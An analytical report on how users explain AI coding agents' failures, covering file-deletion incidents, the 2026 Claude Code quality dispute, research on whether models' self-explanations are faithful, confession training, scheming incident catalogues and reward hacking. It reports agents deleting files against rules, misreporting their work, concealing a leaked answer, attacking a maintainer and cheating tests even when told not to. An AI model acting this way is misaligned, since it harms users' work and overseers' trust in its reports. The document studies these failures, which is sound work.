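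Claude gave a shorter explanation to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In November 2026, Baude asked it to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that Claude told him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." He recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps old versions.

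The files were certainly gone, but no public evidence supports the word "carelessness". Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files. The cause could be a misread instruction, overly broad permissions or a fault in the file tools. Carelessness is a controllable cause in Weiner's sense, so calling the error careless invites anger. It also suggests that the agent only needs to take more care next time, which wouldn't help if the tools were at fault.

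The explanation "Sorry, typo" has the opposite effect, because it makes a serious mistake sound trivial. In August 2026 a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had said this after deleting their files during a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. It ran "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation, on the user's real profile folder.

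That path contained no spelling mistake, though the agent may have meant a typo in the earlier backup command, which the article doesn't show. Tom's Hardware infers that the agent was using Unix-style paths on a Windows computer and mistook the profile folder for a temporary backup. If so, it issued the command it intended but was wrong about what the folder was. Checking the spelling would not have prevented this, but looking inside the folder first probably would have.

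In the fourth case, the agent was wrong even about what had happened. In dwyer.co.za's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), a programmer describes asking Claude Code for a local preview of an article and a list of its five worst typos. Claude Code found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It took its own message as his instruction and published the article. When he questioned it, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

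The programmer's claim that the agent "gaslit" him describes how the reply felt but doesn't establish a motive. A model receives a conversation as a single stream of text, with markers showing who wrote each part. If the harness marked the agent's sentence as the user's, the agent's denial accurately reflected a faulty record. If the sentence carried the agent's marker, the model misread the record. The raw transcript would show which happened, but a screenshot of the chat can't. In a second example from the same post, the agent asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered its own question in the user's voice and stopped.

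People share odd confessions because they are odd, so these cases don't show how often agents give false accounts. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a more ordinary case from September 2026, in which a developer had Claude Code rebuild a test copy of his project. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the working files. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 belonged to the working project. It promptly told him, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", which was true and didn't mention a motive.

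### Testing what models say about themselves

Researchers can test whether a model accurately reports the reasons for its answer by controlling something that influences it. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

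The team also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for picking a wrong answer that the hint pointed to. It learned to exploit this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six setups it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. A user who read that reasoning would take the answer for an honest mistake and miss the reward hacking.

These models wrote their reasoning before they answered. A reason that a model gives afterwards can be less accurate, as another Anthropic team found in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025). The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the computation inside it. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one.

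Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. The evaluation group METR (2025) repeated the hint experiment with clues that a model could use only after working something out, and the reasoning almost always revealed that the model was using them. An agent's reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to how it got around a permission check in several steps than to why it deleted a folder, which takes little working out. Reasoning from the time of the act is worth reading if the product keeps it, but the model may have considered a rule that the reasoning doesn't mention.

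Some self-reports do draw on what happened inside the model. In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), Jack Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also planted the corresponding concept in the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. It apparently drew on its earlier internal states as well as the text. But in a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time. A model can draw on those earlier states only while the original text is in its context, so compaction removes this source of evidence too.

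Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly set preferences, for example how much ceiling height should count. The model's descriptions of these preferences correlated with the real ones at about 0.5, and training it to give accurate descriptions raised this to about 0.75. A model can thus describe its own tendencies with some accuracy. This suggests that asking an agent whether it tends to do something may sometimes be more useful than asking why it did so on one occasion, though nobody seems to have compared the two questions on agents' failures.

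OpenAI has trained a model to report its own misconduct. In "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions" (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a confession after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was under, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any doubts. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. The researchers tried to provoke violations in a dozen kinds of test. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of responses.

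That figure overstates how complete confessions are, because it counts all responses, including those with nothing to confess. When the model had misbehaved, it confessed about three-quarters of the time. The researchers found that most of the missing confessions occurred because the model was confused and didn't recognise that it had broken an instruction. The conditions were also better than those facing a user who types "What have you done?" an hour later, because the model still had its reasoning in its context and followed a fixed format.

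Models can misjudge even how well they performed a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which chatbots and people estimated their own scores on several tasks. Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches correctly on average, but afterward estimated that it had got about 14 right. The researchers still recommend asking chatbots how confident they are, because low confidence is a good sign that an answer can't be trusted. Likewise, if an agent says it isn't sure why something happened, its explanation probably can't be trusted.

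### How a confession changes the diagnosis

An agent that says "I ignored your rule" is claiming both that it broke the rule and that it had the rule in its context at the time and disregarded it. The user can usually verify the first claim. The confession is poor evidence for the second, since the user has often just quoted the rule in the question, which puts it back into the context. The Replit agent told Lemkin, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it", as quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. His rule was in an instruction file, so the agent is more likely to have had it than Yue's agent, whose rule existed only in the chat. But being able to quote the file afterwards doesn't show that the agent had the rule when it acted, because it could have read the file after the error.

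Stuart and Kneer's fertilizer experiment suggests that users will blame an agent more for a deletion if it tells them "I knew the rule" than if they find the deletion in a log. An agent's account can also reduce the blame it gets. Calling the error a "typo" encourages the user to see a one-time slip when the agent may regularly delete folders without looking inside, and saying "that was your message" shifts the blame to the user.

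No experiment seems to have tested this directly by showing people the same failure with different confessions and asking whether the agent meant to break the rule. Experiments on machine apologies have mostly measured trust or liking. "Who Should I Blame?" (Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, 2006) came somewhat closer. People worked with a robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and when it explained itself, they blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot less. But the study measured blame rather than perceived intent, and the robot's explanations were true.

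### What a user can check instead

It makes sense to stop the agent and copy the session record before asking it anything. Further conversation can trigger compaction, and the agent may alter the files while trying to repair them.

The command log is usually the best place to start, because it records the agent's actions in order. In the backup case, one line of the log is enough to cast doubt on the typo explanation. In Lemkin's case, the order of events would show whether the database was already empty when the agent ran its command. A log of tool calls also shows whether a claimed action took place.

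Comparing file versions shows what changed, including changes the agent didn't mention. Programmers usually do this with Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project, and other people can use the version history of a service such as Dropbox. The older copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In the September case, the agent also damaged the developer's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. Baude's notes survived because Dropbox kept its own copies.

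Finding out whether the agent had the rule is harder, since the chat window may show messages that are no longer in the context. The user needs the text that the harness sent to the model just before the act, including any compaction summary, the loaded instruction files and the markers showing who wrote each message. If the rule was missing from that text, the agent can't have disregarded it at that moment, even if it later confessed to doing so. It also helps to know which model was running. Many products don't show all of this, and saved transcripts can leave out text that the harness inserted.

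The agent can still help with the search if the user asks for things that are easy to verify. For example, the user can ask which command removed the files and where it appears in the log, then check the answer. The user can also ask the agent to quote the rule and say which file or message it came from, as long as the user doesn't repeat the rule first. A new session given only the log may be more useful than the old one, because it has no earlier apology to stay consistent with.

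## How often do users find the real cause?

Nobody has a good figure for how often users find the real cause, because no large study has both users' explanations of failures and confirmed causes to compare them with. Session logs show what users objected to, and issue trackers show which complaints turned out to be defects. In a few public disputes, the company later published the causes it had found, so users' explanations can be compared with them more directly.

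### What session logs show

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects. They looked for pushback, meaning a user's correction, rejection, complaint or interruption, and had a language model, GPT-5.4, describe the breakdown behind it. The model proposed 29,896 breakdown episodes, but a second check rejected almost half. In one common mistake, the model blamed the agent for something that wasn't in the log.

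GPT-5.4 then labelled what went wrong in the remaining 16,118 episodes. An episode could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the task | 10.20% |
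| Ran malformed commands | 2.87% |
| Other | 0.34% |

It also labelled why.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clearly received instruction | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% |
| Acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
| Expanded the scope of the task | 9.47% |
| Lost earlier context | 4.30% |
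| Let a default override an explicit constraint | 2.44% |

The most common cause, "instruction-following failure", explains very little. Tang and colleagues used it as a residual category, and it accounts for 73.68% of the episodes in which an agent broke a constraint. Saying that an agent broke a rule because it failed to follow the rule only repeats the symptom. So does saying that an agent went beyond the task because it expanded the scope, which is the listed cause in 66.99% of those episodes.

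A chat log usually doesn't show whether an instruction was still in the model's context, so some of these failures may have happened because the instruction was lost. The 4.30% for lost context is therefore probably too low.

In more than a quarter of episodes, the conversation didn't reveal the cause. The share rises to 49.50% for faulty code and 48.17% for misreported work. A user who says that an agent "lied" about finishing a job is often claiming to know a cause that even the whole conversation doesn't reveal.

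Even experts with the log in front of them and no stake in the outcome often couldn't agree on why an agent had failed. Two researchers separately labelled 100 episodes. They agreed on what went wrong in 79% of them, but chose the same causes in only 65%. GPT-5.4 matched the causes they finally agreed on 72% of the time. These measures are strict, because two people who shared one label but differed on a second counted as disagreeing.

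The list of causes also has no entry for a fault in the harness or a change by the company. An episode with either cause would have ended up under another label, most likely "cannot determine" or "instruction-following failure". Most of the logs didn't record which model was running, so nobody could have noticed a change of model from them.

The clearest evidence against users is that their own requests are often incomplete. Tang and colleagues found that when an agent misread what the developer wanted, the request had left out something important in 44.10% of cases. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and got a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled. The agent's reading was plausible. The developer may well have blamed the agent, but we can't tell because Tang and colleagues didn't record users' explanations.

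### Reports that turn out to be defects

Zhang's study of the Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI trackers gives a rough idea of how often users are right when they report that the software is broken. Zhang started with 6,051 closed reports labeled as bugs and kept 3,864 of them, or 64%. The rest were duplicates, concerned abandoned versions or features, came from developers testing the tracker, or described no real defect, for example because the user had misused the tool. Zhang doesn't give a number for each group, so at most 36% were false alarms. Reports that were still open might look different.

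Most of the confirmed defects were in the harness. Tool invocation, where the harness turns the model's output into an action, accounted for 37.6%, and command execution for another 25%. In one Codex report, the agent displayed an edit to a file but didn't apply it. A user who saw only the unchanged file could easily have thought the agent was lazy or had made a false report.

Zhang generally didn't count a model's one-off mistake as a bug, and counted a misread instruction only if the problem persisted when the user reworded the prompt. These rules exclude much of what users complain about on Reddit, so the 62.6% figure for the harness doesn't apply to agents' misbehavior as a whole. A confirmed defect also doesn't mean that the user knew where it was.

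### The dispute over Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a widespread suspicion that Anthropic had deliberately "nerfed" the model, either to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. A rival theory was that the agent had not changed, and that users had grown used to it and begun to notice its flaws.

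The most detailed complaint was issue 42796 on GitHub, which Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed in early April. Ben Vanik analysed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). Claude wrote his report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from the logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects between 30 January and 1 April.

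| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

These numbers fit the complaint that Claude had stopped checking things before acting. Vanik attributed this to a cut in how much the model reasoned. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text in early March, but each hidden block still had a signature. In blocks where both were visible, the signature's length correlated closely with the text's length (0.971). Judging by the signatures, the median block had already shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

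The report has serious weaknesses as a diagnosis, because it compares different work in different weeks instead of repeating one task. Files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last days of January and the first full week of February, when Vanik was still happy with the results, so that ratio evidently depends a great deal on the work.

Several other figures are weaker evidence than they look. Vanik wrote a hook to stop Claude from ending a job early or disowning a failure, and it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to those behaviors, so it may not have fired earlier only because it didn't exist yet. The daily counts in the report also add up to 176, and the counts by category to 149. The report also says that requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March. Its February total is 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts,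 which can't be complete if each prompt needs at least one request, and Vanik was also running many more agents in March.

The report's analysis of time of day shows how people can hold on to a suspicion despite contrary evidence. Some users believed that quality fell during American working hours, when demand was high. After Claude Code hid the reasoning, Vanik estimated that it was shorter outside working hours (485 characters) than during them (589), the opposite of what the theory predicted. The report still concludes that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, because the amount now varied more from hour to hour. But the most extreme hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning.

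### What Anthropic found

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed out that users could raise it again.

Cherny then read transcripts of five sessions that a user had sent him. He wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that these sessions had used high effort throughout, so the default couldn't be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up things such as a list of software packages. He suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

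On 23 April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| In effect | Change | Stated purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Claude Code deleted old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn | Faster, cheaper resumption of old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
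| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final reply | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The deletion bug is a good example of a software fault that can look like a trait of the model. The harness was deleting Claude's reasoning, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. A user would have seen an agent contradict itself or repeat work, and might have thought it was stubborn or inattentive. Nothing in the chat would have shown the deletion.

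Anthropic also had trouble finding the cause. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. It had passed code reviews and automated tests. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause, and a user working alone had very little chance of doing so.

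### What users got right and wrong

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse. They also correctly noticed forgetfulness, less reasoning and usage limits that ran out unusually fast. Anthropic thinks the deletion bug caused the problem with usage limits. Users growing used to the agent did not fully explain their complaints, and users who blamed themselves were also wrong. Nolan quotes Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai, who complained that people had made users question the quality of their own work.

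The users were mostly wrong about the source. The API, through which other software can use the same models directly, was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the fault was in the harness and that "the models themselves were not to blame". That is correct about the trained networks, but a user whose agent reasons less by default has in practice been given a weaker model. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because anyone who knew about the setting could change it back.

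Claude Code also announced the change of default in a dialog, but most users kept the new setting, and some presumably didn't connect it with what they saw later.

The motive is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet each of the three changes was meant to make the model process or produce less text, which would also save computing power, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Either a wish to shorten waits or a shortage of computers could easily have led to these changes. But the deletion bug doesn't fit the theory of deliberate rationing, because it stopped the system from reusing earlier computation, so requests took more computing power to serve.

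InfoQ (2026) observed that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit closely matched Anthropic's account, although that account didn't verify all her claims. The dates match less well. Vanik's figures began to worsen in mid-February, weeks before the first of the three changes. His estimate of reasoning length was about 560 characters at the start of March and 600 after the 12th, so the lower default did not visibly reduce it. Adaptive thinking or the new model Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in Claude Code in February, could explain an earlier decline, but neither is among the three causes.

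Complaints also continued after the fixes. One user told Anthropic after the announcement that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days, although the last fix had gone out on 20 April. There may have been another fault, or the user may have started to see ordinary mistakes as signs of decline.

Independent measurements gave conflicting results. The security firm TrustedSec reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so these tests show hardly any decline.

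### Earlier complaints about weakened models

Anthropic had a similar dispute in 2025, with a different cause. After complaints in August and early September, it opened an incident on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and closed it on 17 September with a technical explanation. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

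The faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to servers set up for a different context size. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted some output, and the third came from an error in compiling the code that helps choose the next word.

Most users at the worst hour would have seen nothing wrong with their requests. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the routing was also "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore disagree about whether it had got worse and both be right about their own sessions. Switching harnesses might have helped in 2026, but here it wouldn't have repaired the servers.

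The 2023 complaints about GPT-4 are an older and less clear case. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared its March and June versions in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" and reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the drop reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability.

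By December 2023 users were calling GPT-4 "lazy" because it left code unfinished or told them to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the behavior wasn't intentional. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea that the model had learned to slow down before the holidays. Its answers averaged 4,086 characters when he told it the date was in December and 4,298 when he told it the date was in May. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, couldn't reproduce the result. In January 2024 OpenAI released a version that it said was meant to reduce "laziness". Users seem to have been right that the model had this tendency, but nobody outside the company could identify the cause.

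### The 48,000 deleted files

In the September 2026 case, Claude Code appears to have broken a clear rule when it deleted 48,218 working files. According to InternetUA, the developer had told it to make repairs in copies and leave the original files alone. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described the agent as "going rogue".

The test copy reportedly pointed to the working files through junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook them for real folders. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written.

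A path that runs through a junction looks as if it lies inside the test copy, so the agent could have deleted the originals while every path in its script appeared to comply with the rule. InternetUA reports two details that support this explanation. The agent was supposed to remove about 7,300 of the deleted files, and it had completed ten other repair jobs without trouble. Only the eleventh job involved rebuilding the test copy.

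Many people on Reddit blamed the developer, mainly for keeping no remote backup. A backup would have saved the files, but it wouldn't have stopped the deletion. The commenters were explaining who could have prevented the loss, not what caused the deletion, so a developer who agreed with them might buy a backup service and run the same script again.

If this account is right, the deletion was a bug in a program the model wrote. The bug could also reflect a trait, if the model often writes clean-up scripts that don't check for links. That would be easy to test by making a dummy folder with a junction in it and asking the model for a clean-up script ten times. The public account depends on one developer's post, which is no longer on Reddit.

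OpenAI found a comparable mechanism in July 2026, after users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said the deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. He explained that the model tried to change HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's main folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the main folder by mistake.

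Sottiaux blamed the loss on an "honest mistake" by the model, while Willison called it a Codex bug. Both descriptions fit, because the loss required both a tendency of the model and a setting that allowed the command to run. OpenAI found the pattern by comparing several reports, which no single user had.

### Kelley's covariation test

The psychologist Harold Kelley described this kind of comparison in "Attribution Theory in Social Psychology" (1967). His principle is that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. He proposed checking consistency (whether the same person reacts the same way to the same thing each time), distinctiveness (whether the person reacts this way only to that thing), and consensus (whether other people react to it the same way).

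Suppose Maria sends back the soup at a restaurant. If she sends it back on every visit, never sends back soup elsewhere, and other diners send it back too, the soup is probably bad. If she sends it back on every visit but also sends back soup everywhere else, and nobody else complains, the cause is probably Maria. If she has sent it back only once in many visits, the cause is most likely something about that evening.

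When an agent breaks a rule, a user can check consistency by running the same task again, distinctiveness by giving the agent other rules and tasks, and consensus by giving the same task to other models. If the agent breaks many different rules that other models follow, the cause is probably a trait of the agent. If every model breaks one particular rule, the rule itself is worth checking.

Users can easily misjudge why a failure keeps recurring. Tang and colleagues found that failures tended to recur in successive sessions on the same project, especially malformed commands, which were about four times as likely as usual after a session that contained one. A wrong path in the project's files would produce the same pattern as a habit of the agent. Trying the agent on a different project would help users tell which is the cause.

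Most users have to judge from a single incident. Kelley suggested that people in this position rely on causal schemas, which are general assumptions about what usually causes that kind of effect. For users of agents, the schema is often a folk theory learned from other users.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. At the start of a long session, a user tells an agent not to edit a project's test files. The user later saves a copy of the project and the session, then runs the next job ten times from that copy. The agent edits the test files in six of the runs.

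The user then changes one thing at a time, with ten runs for each change. One change is to restate the rule just before the job. Another is to give the job and the rule to the same model in a fresh session. The last is to have another model continue the original long session. The table shows roughly how many runs would break the rule under different explanations.

| Explanation | As before | Rule restated | Fresh session | Another model |
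|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness lost the rule | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The model tends to break such rules | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| The model breaks them only in long sessions | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| The rule is unclear or conflicts with the job | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent breaks the rule in one of ten runs when the user restates it, in none in a fresh session, and in five with another model, the results fit a lost rule. If it instead breaks the rule six times when the user restates it, five times in a fresh session, and once with another model, that suggests the original model is at fault. A fresh session alone can't identify a lost rule, because it both restores the rule and shortens the context. Restating the rule in the long session restores it without shortening the context.

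These runs can't distinguish a trait from willful disregard, because in either case the model would keep breaking a rule it has just received. They also can't show whether the company recently changed something. The user would need to run the job on an older version of the model or the harness to check that.

Ten runs of each kind are enough to detect a large difference but not a moderate one. If restating the rule had no effect, the chance of a split as lopsided as six failures against none would be about 0.5%. For six against three it would be about 18%, too high to rule out luck. Reliably distinguishing true failure rates of 60% and 30% takes about 40 runs of each kind. An intermediate result may also be real, as in the inbox experiment, where restating the rule made deletions rarer but didn't end them. That would suggest that a lost rule and a trait both contributed.

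The runs have to take place on a copy of the files, because the agent may delete some of them. Both models should start from the same summary. If the harness compacts the session again during the test, the replacement model may write a better summary that keeps the rule, which would make a problem with summaries look like a trait of the first model. The company may also update something during the test, so alternating between the versions is safer than finishing one before starting the next.

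A similar comparison could have narrowed down the cause in the Claude Code dispute: running one fixed task every day, both in Claude Code and directly through the API with the reasoning effort held constant. A decline in both would have pointed to the model or its servers, as in 2025, and a decline only in Claude Code to the harness. But a task that finished in ten minutes would never have triggered the deletion bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

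## When is it right to say that an agent disobeyed on purpose?

Rerunning a task can show that an agent had lost a rule, but it can't distinguish a trait from willful disregard. Calling the behavior willful disregard requires evidence that the agent believed the rule applied and broke it anyway. Several groups now collect incidents that seem to provide such evidence, many of them from users' posts. Researchers disagree about what these incidents show, mainly because a post usually records only what the agent did, which could have several explanations.

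### From a complaint to an incident

For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched posts on X for signs of scheming. It collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read those posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9.

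A post needed a score of at least 5 to count. To score 5, it had to show behavior that looked misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence could be partial and the behavior minor. 895 posts met the threshold, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored as high as 8. In that case, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't explicitly call for such an attack.

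Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as behavior that is both misaligned and covert, but they count an incident as "scheming-related" if it has either feature. Their 698 incidents can therefore include cases that don't meet their definition of scheming, such as an agent openly deleting a file against instructions.

Two of their examples are familiar. One appears to be Yue's inbox, where the entry describes the agent as "explicitly ignoring" her orders to stop. In the other, an agent wrote "Please deploy" and then attributed the message to its user, which the entry treats as a false claim. But the harness may have held back Yue's messages or labelled the other agent's message as the user's, and a screenshot can't rule out either. Other entries rely on confessions, which are weak evidence of motive. In one, an agent said it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry".

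To check the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, so it reads a post about as well as an expert. But the experts also had only the posts to go on, so the agreement doesn't show that the experts or the model identified the right cause.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more complaining alone doesn't explain the increase. The researchers acknowledge that it could come from wider use of agents, more capable agents or changes in what people report. OpenClaw, for example, came out a month into the study. An unsigned web summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives a count of 306 for July 2026, almost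 double the figure for June. This is slightly below the 319 of February and March, so the rise doesn't seem to have been steady.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only cases in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions", 44 of them in the June 2026 version. Because an incident must look deliberate to be included, the catalogue can't show what share of misbehavior is deliberate. Few of the cases come directly from users. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models, and two came from anonymous companies.

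METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). It sets four levels for each, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7, which was the subject of seven of the incidents, then places incidents within a level. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs.

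*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which discusses METR's findings, describes an agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to a problem. The agent widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". This is much better evidence of concealment than a deleted folder, because it's hard to think of a reason to widen the margin except to hide where the answer came from. Even so, METR doesn't conclude that such agents have coherent long-term goals.

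The third collection, rewardhacking.org, is the least selective. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* describes it as 3,607 reports from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, and nobody verified them individually. The model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, meaning that the agent did its task but also did something unauthorised. It labelled 43.1% as "other misalignment", which does not explain the behaviour. Almost four-fifths of the incidents caused negligible or minor harm.

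Only 6.0% of the reports on rewardhacking.org have the label "reward hacking". The site's makers use the term much more broadly in *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, where they blame reward hacking both for agents that do too little and claim success, and for agents that override permissions to get a job done. They write of the first kind that "the model lied, but not necessarily maliciously". Whether that is coherent depends on how training produces the behavior.

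### How training can reward cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often a set of automatic tests, a model that predicts human ratings, or both. It can't check everything the developer wants.

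Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to fix a difficult bug. Four fix it, six produce code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and 90 fail. If the grader only runs the test, all ten passing attempts get the same score, so training reinforces six cheats and only four real fixes. On an easy bug with 80 real fixes, the same six cheats would have far less influence. A habit of cheating learned on hard bugs can carry over to work for users, where there is no grader.

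The oldest examples of reward hacking don't involve anything like a decision to disobey. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls a program that steered a boat in circles in a racing game, collecting bonuses, because that scored better than finishing the race. But *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and cheat on purpose. In one case Rogero quotes, an OpenAI model in training noticed that the tests checked only whether a program finished, planned to skip the real work, and wrote "Let's hack".

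Telling a model not to cheat may do little. Rogero reproduces figures that METR published in 2025 for one model and task:

| Added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to approaches that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, but with the term "reward hack" | 70% |
| A claim that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

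Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests a small number of runs, so the differences between the wordings may be noise. But the model clearly cheated most of the time, even when told not to. A strongly reinforced habit that one sentence can't override would produce the same numbers as willful disregard, which is what a user would naturally call this behavior.

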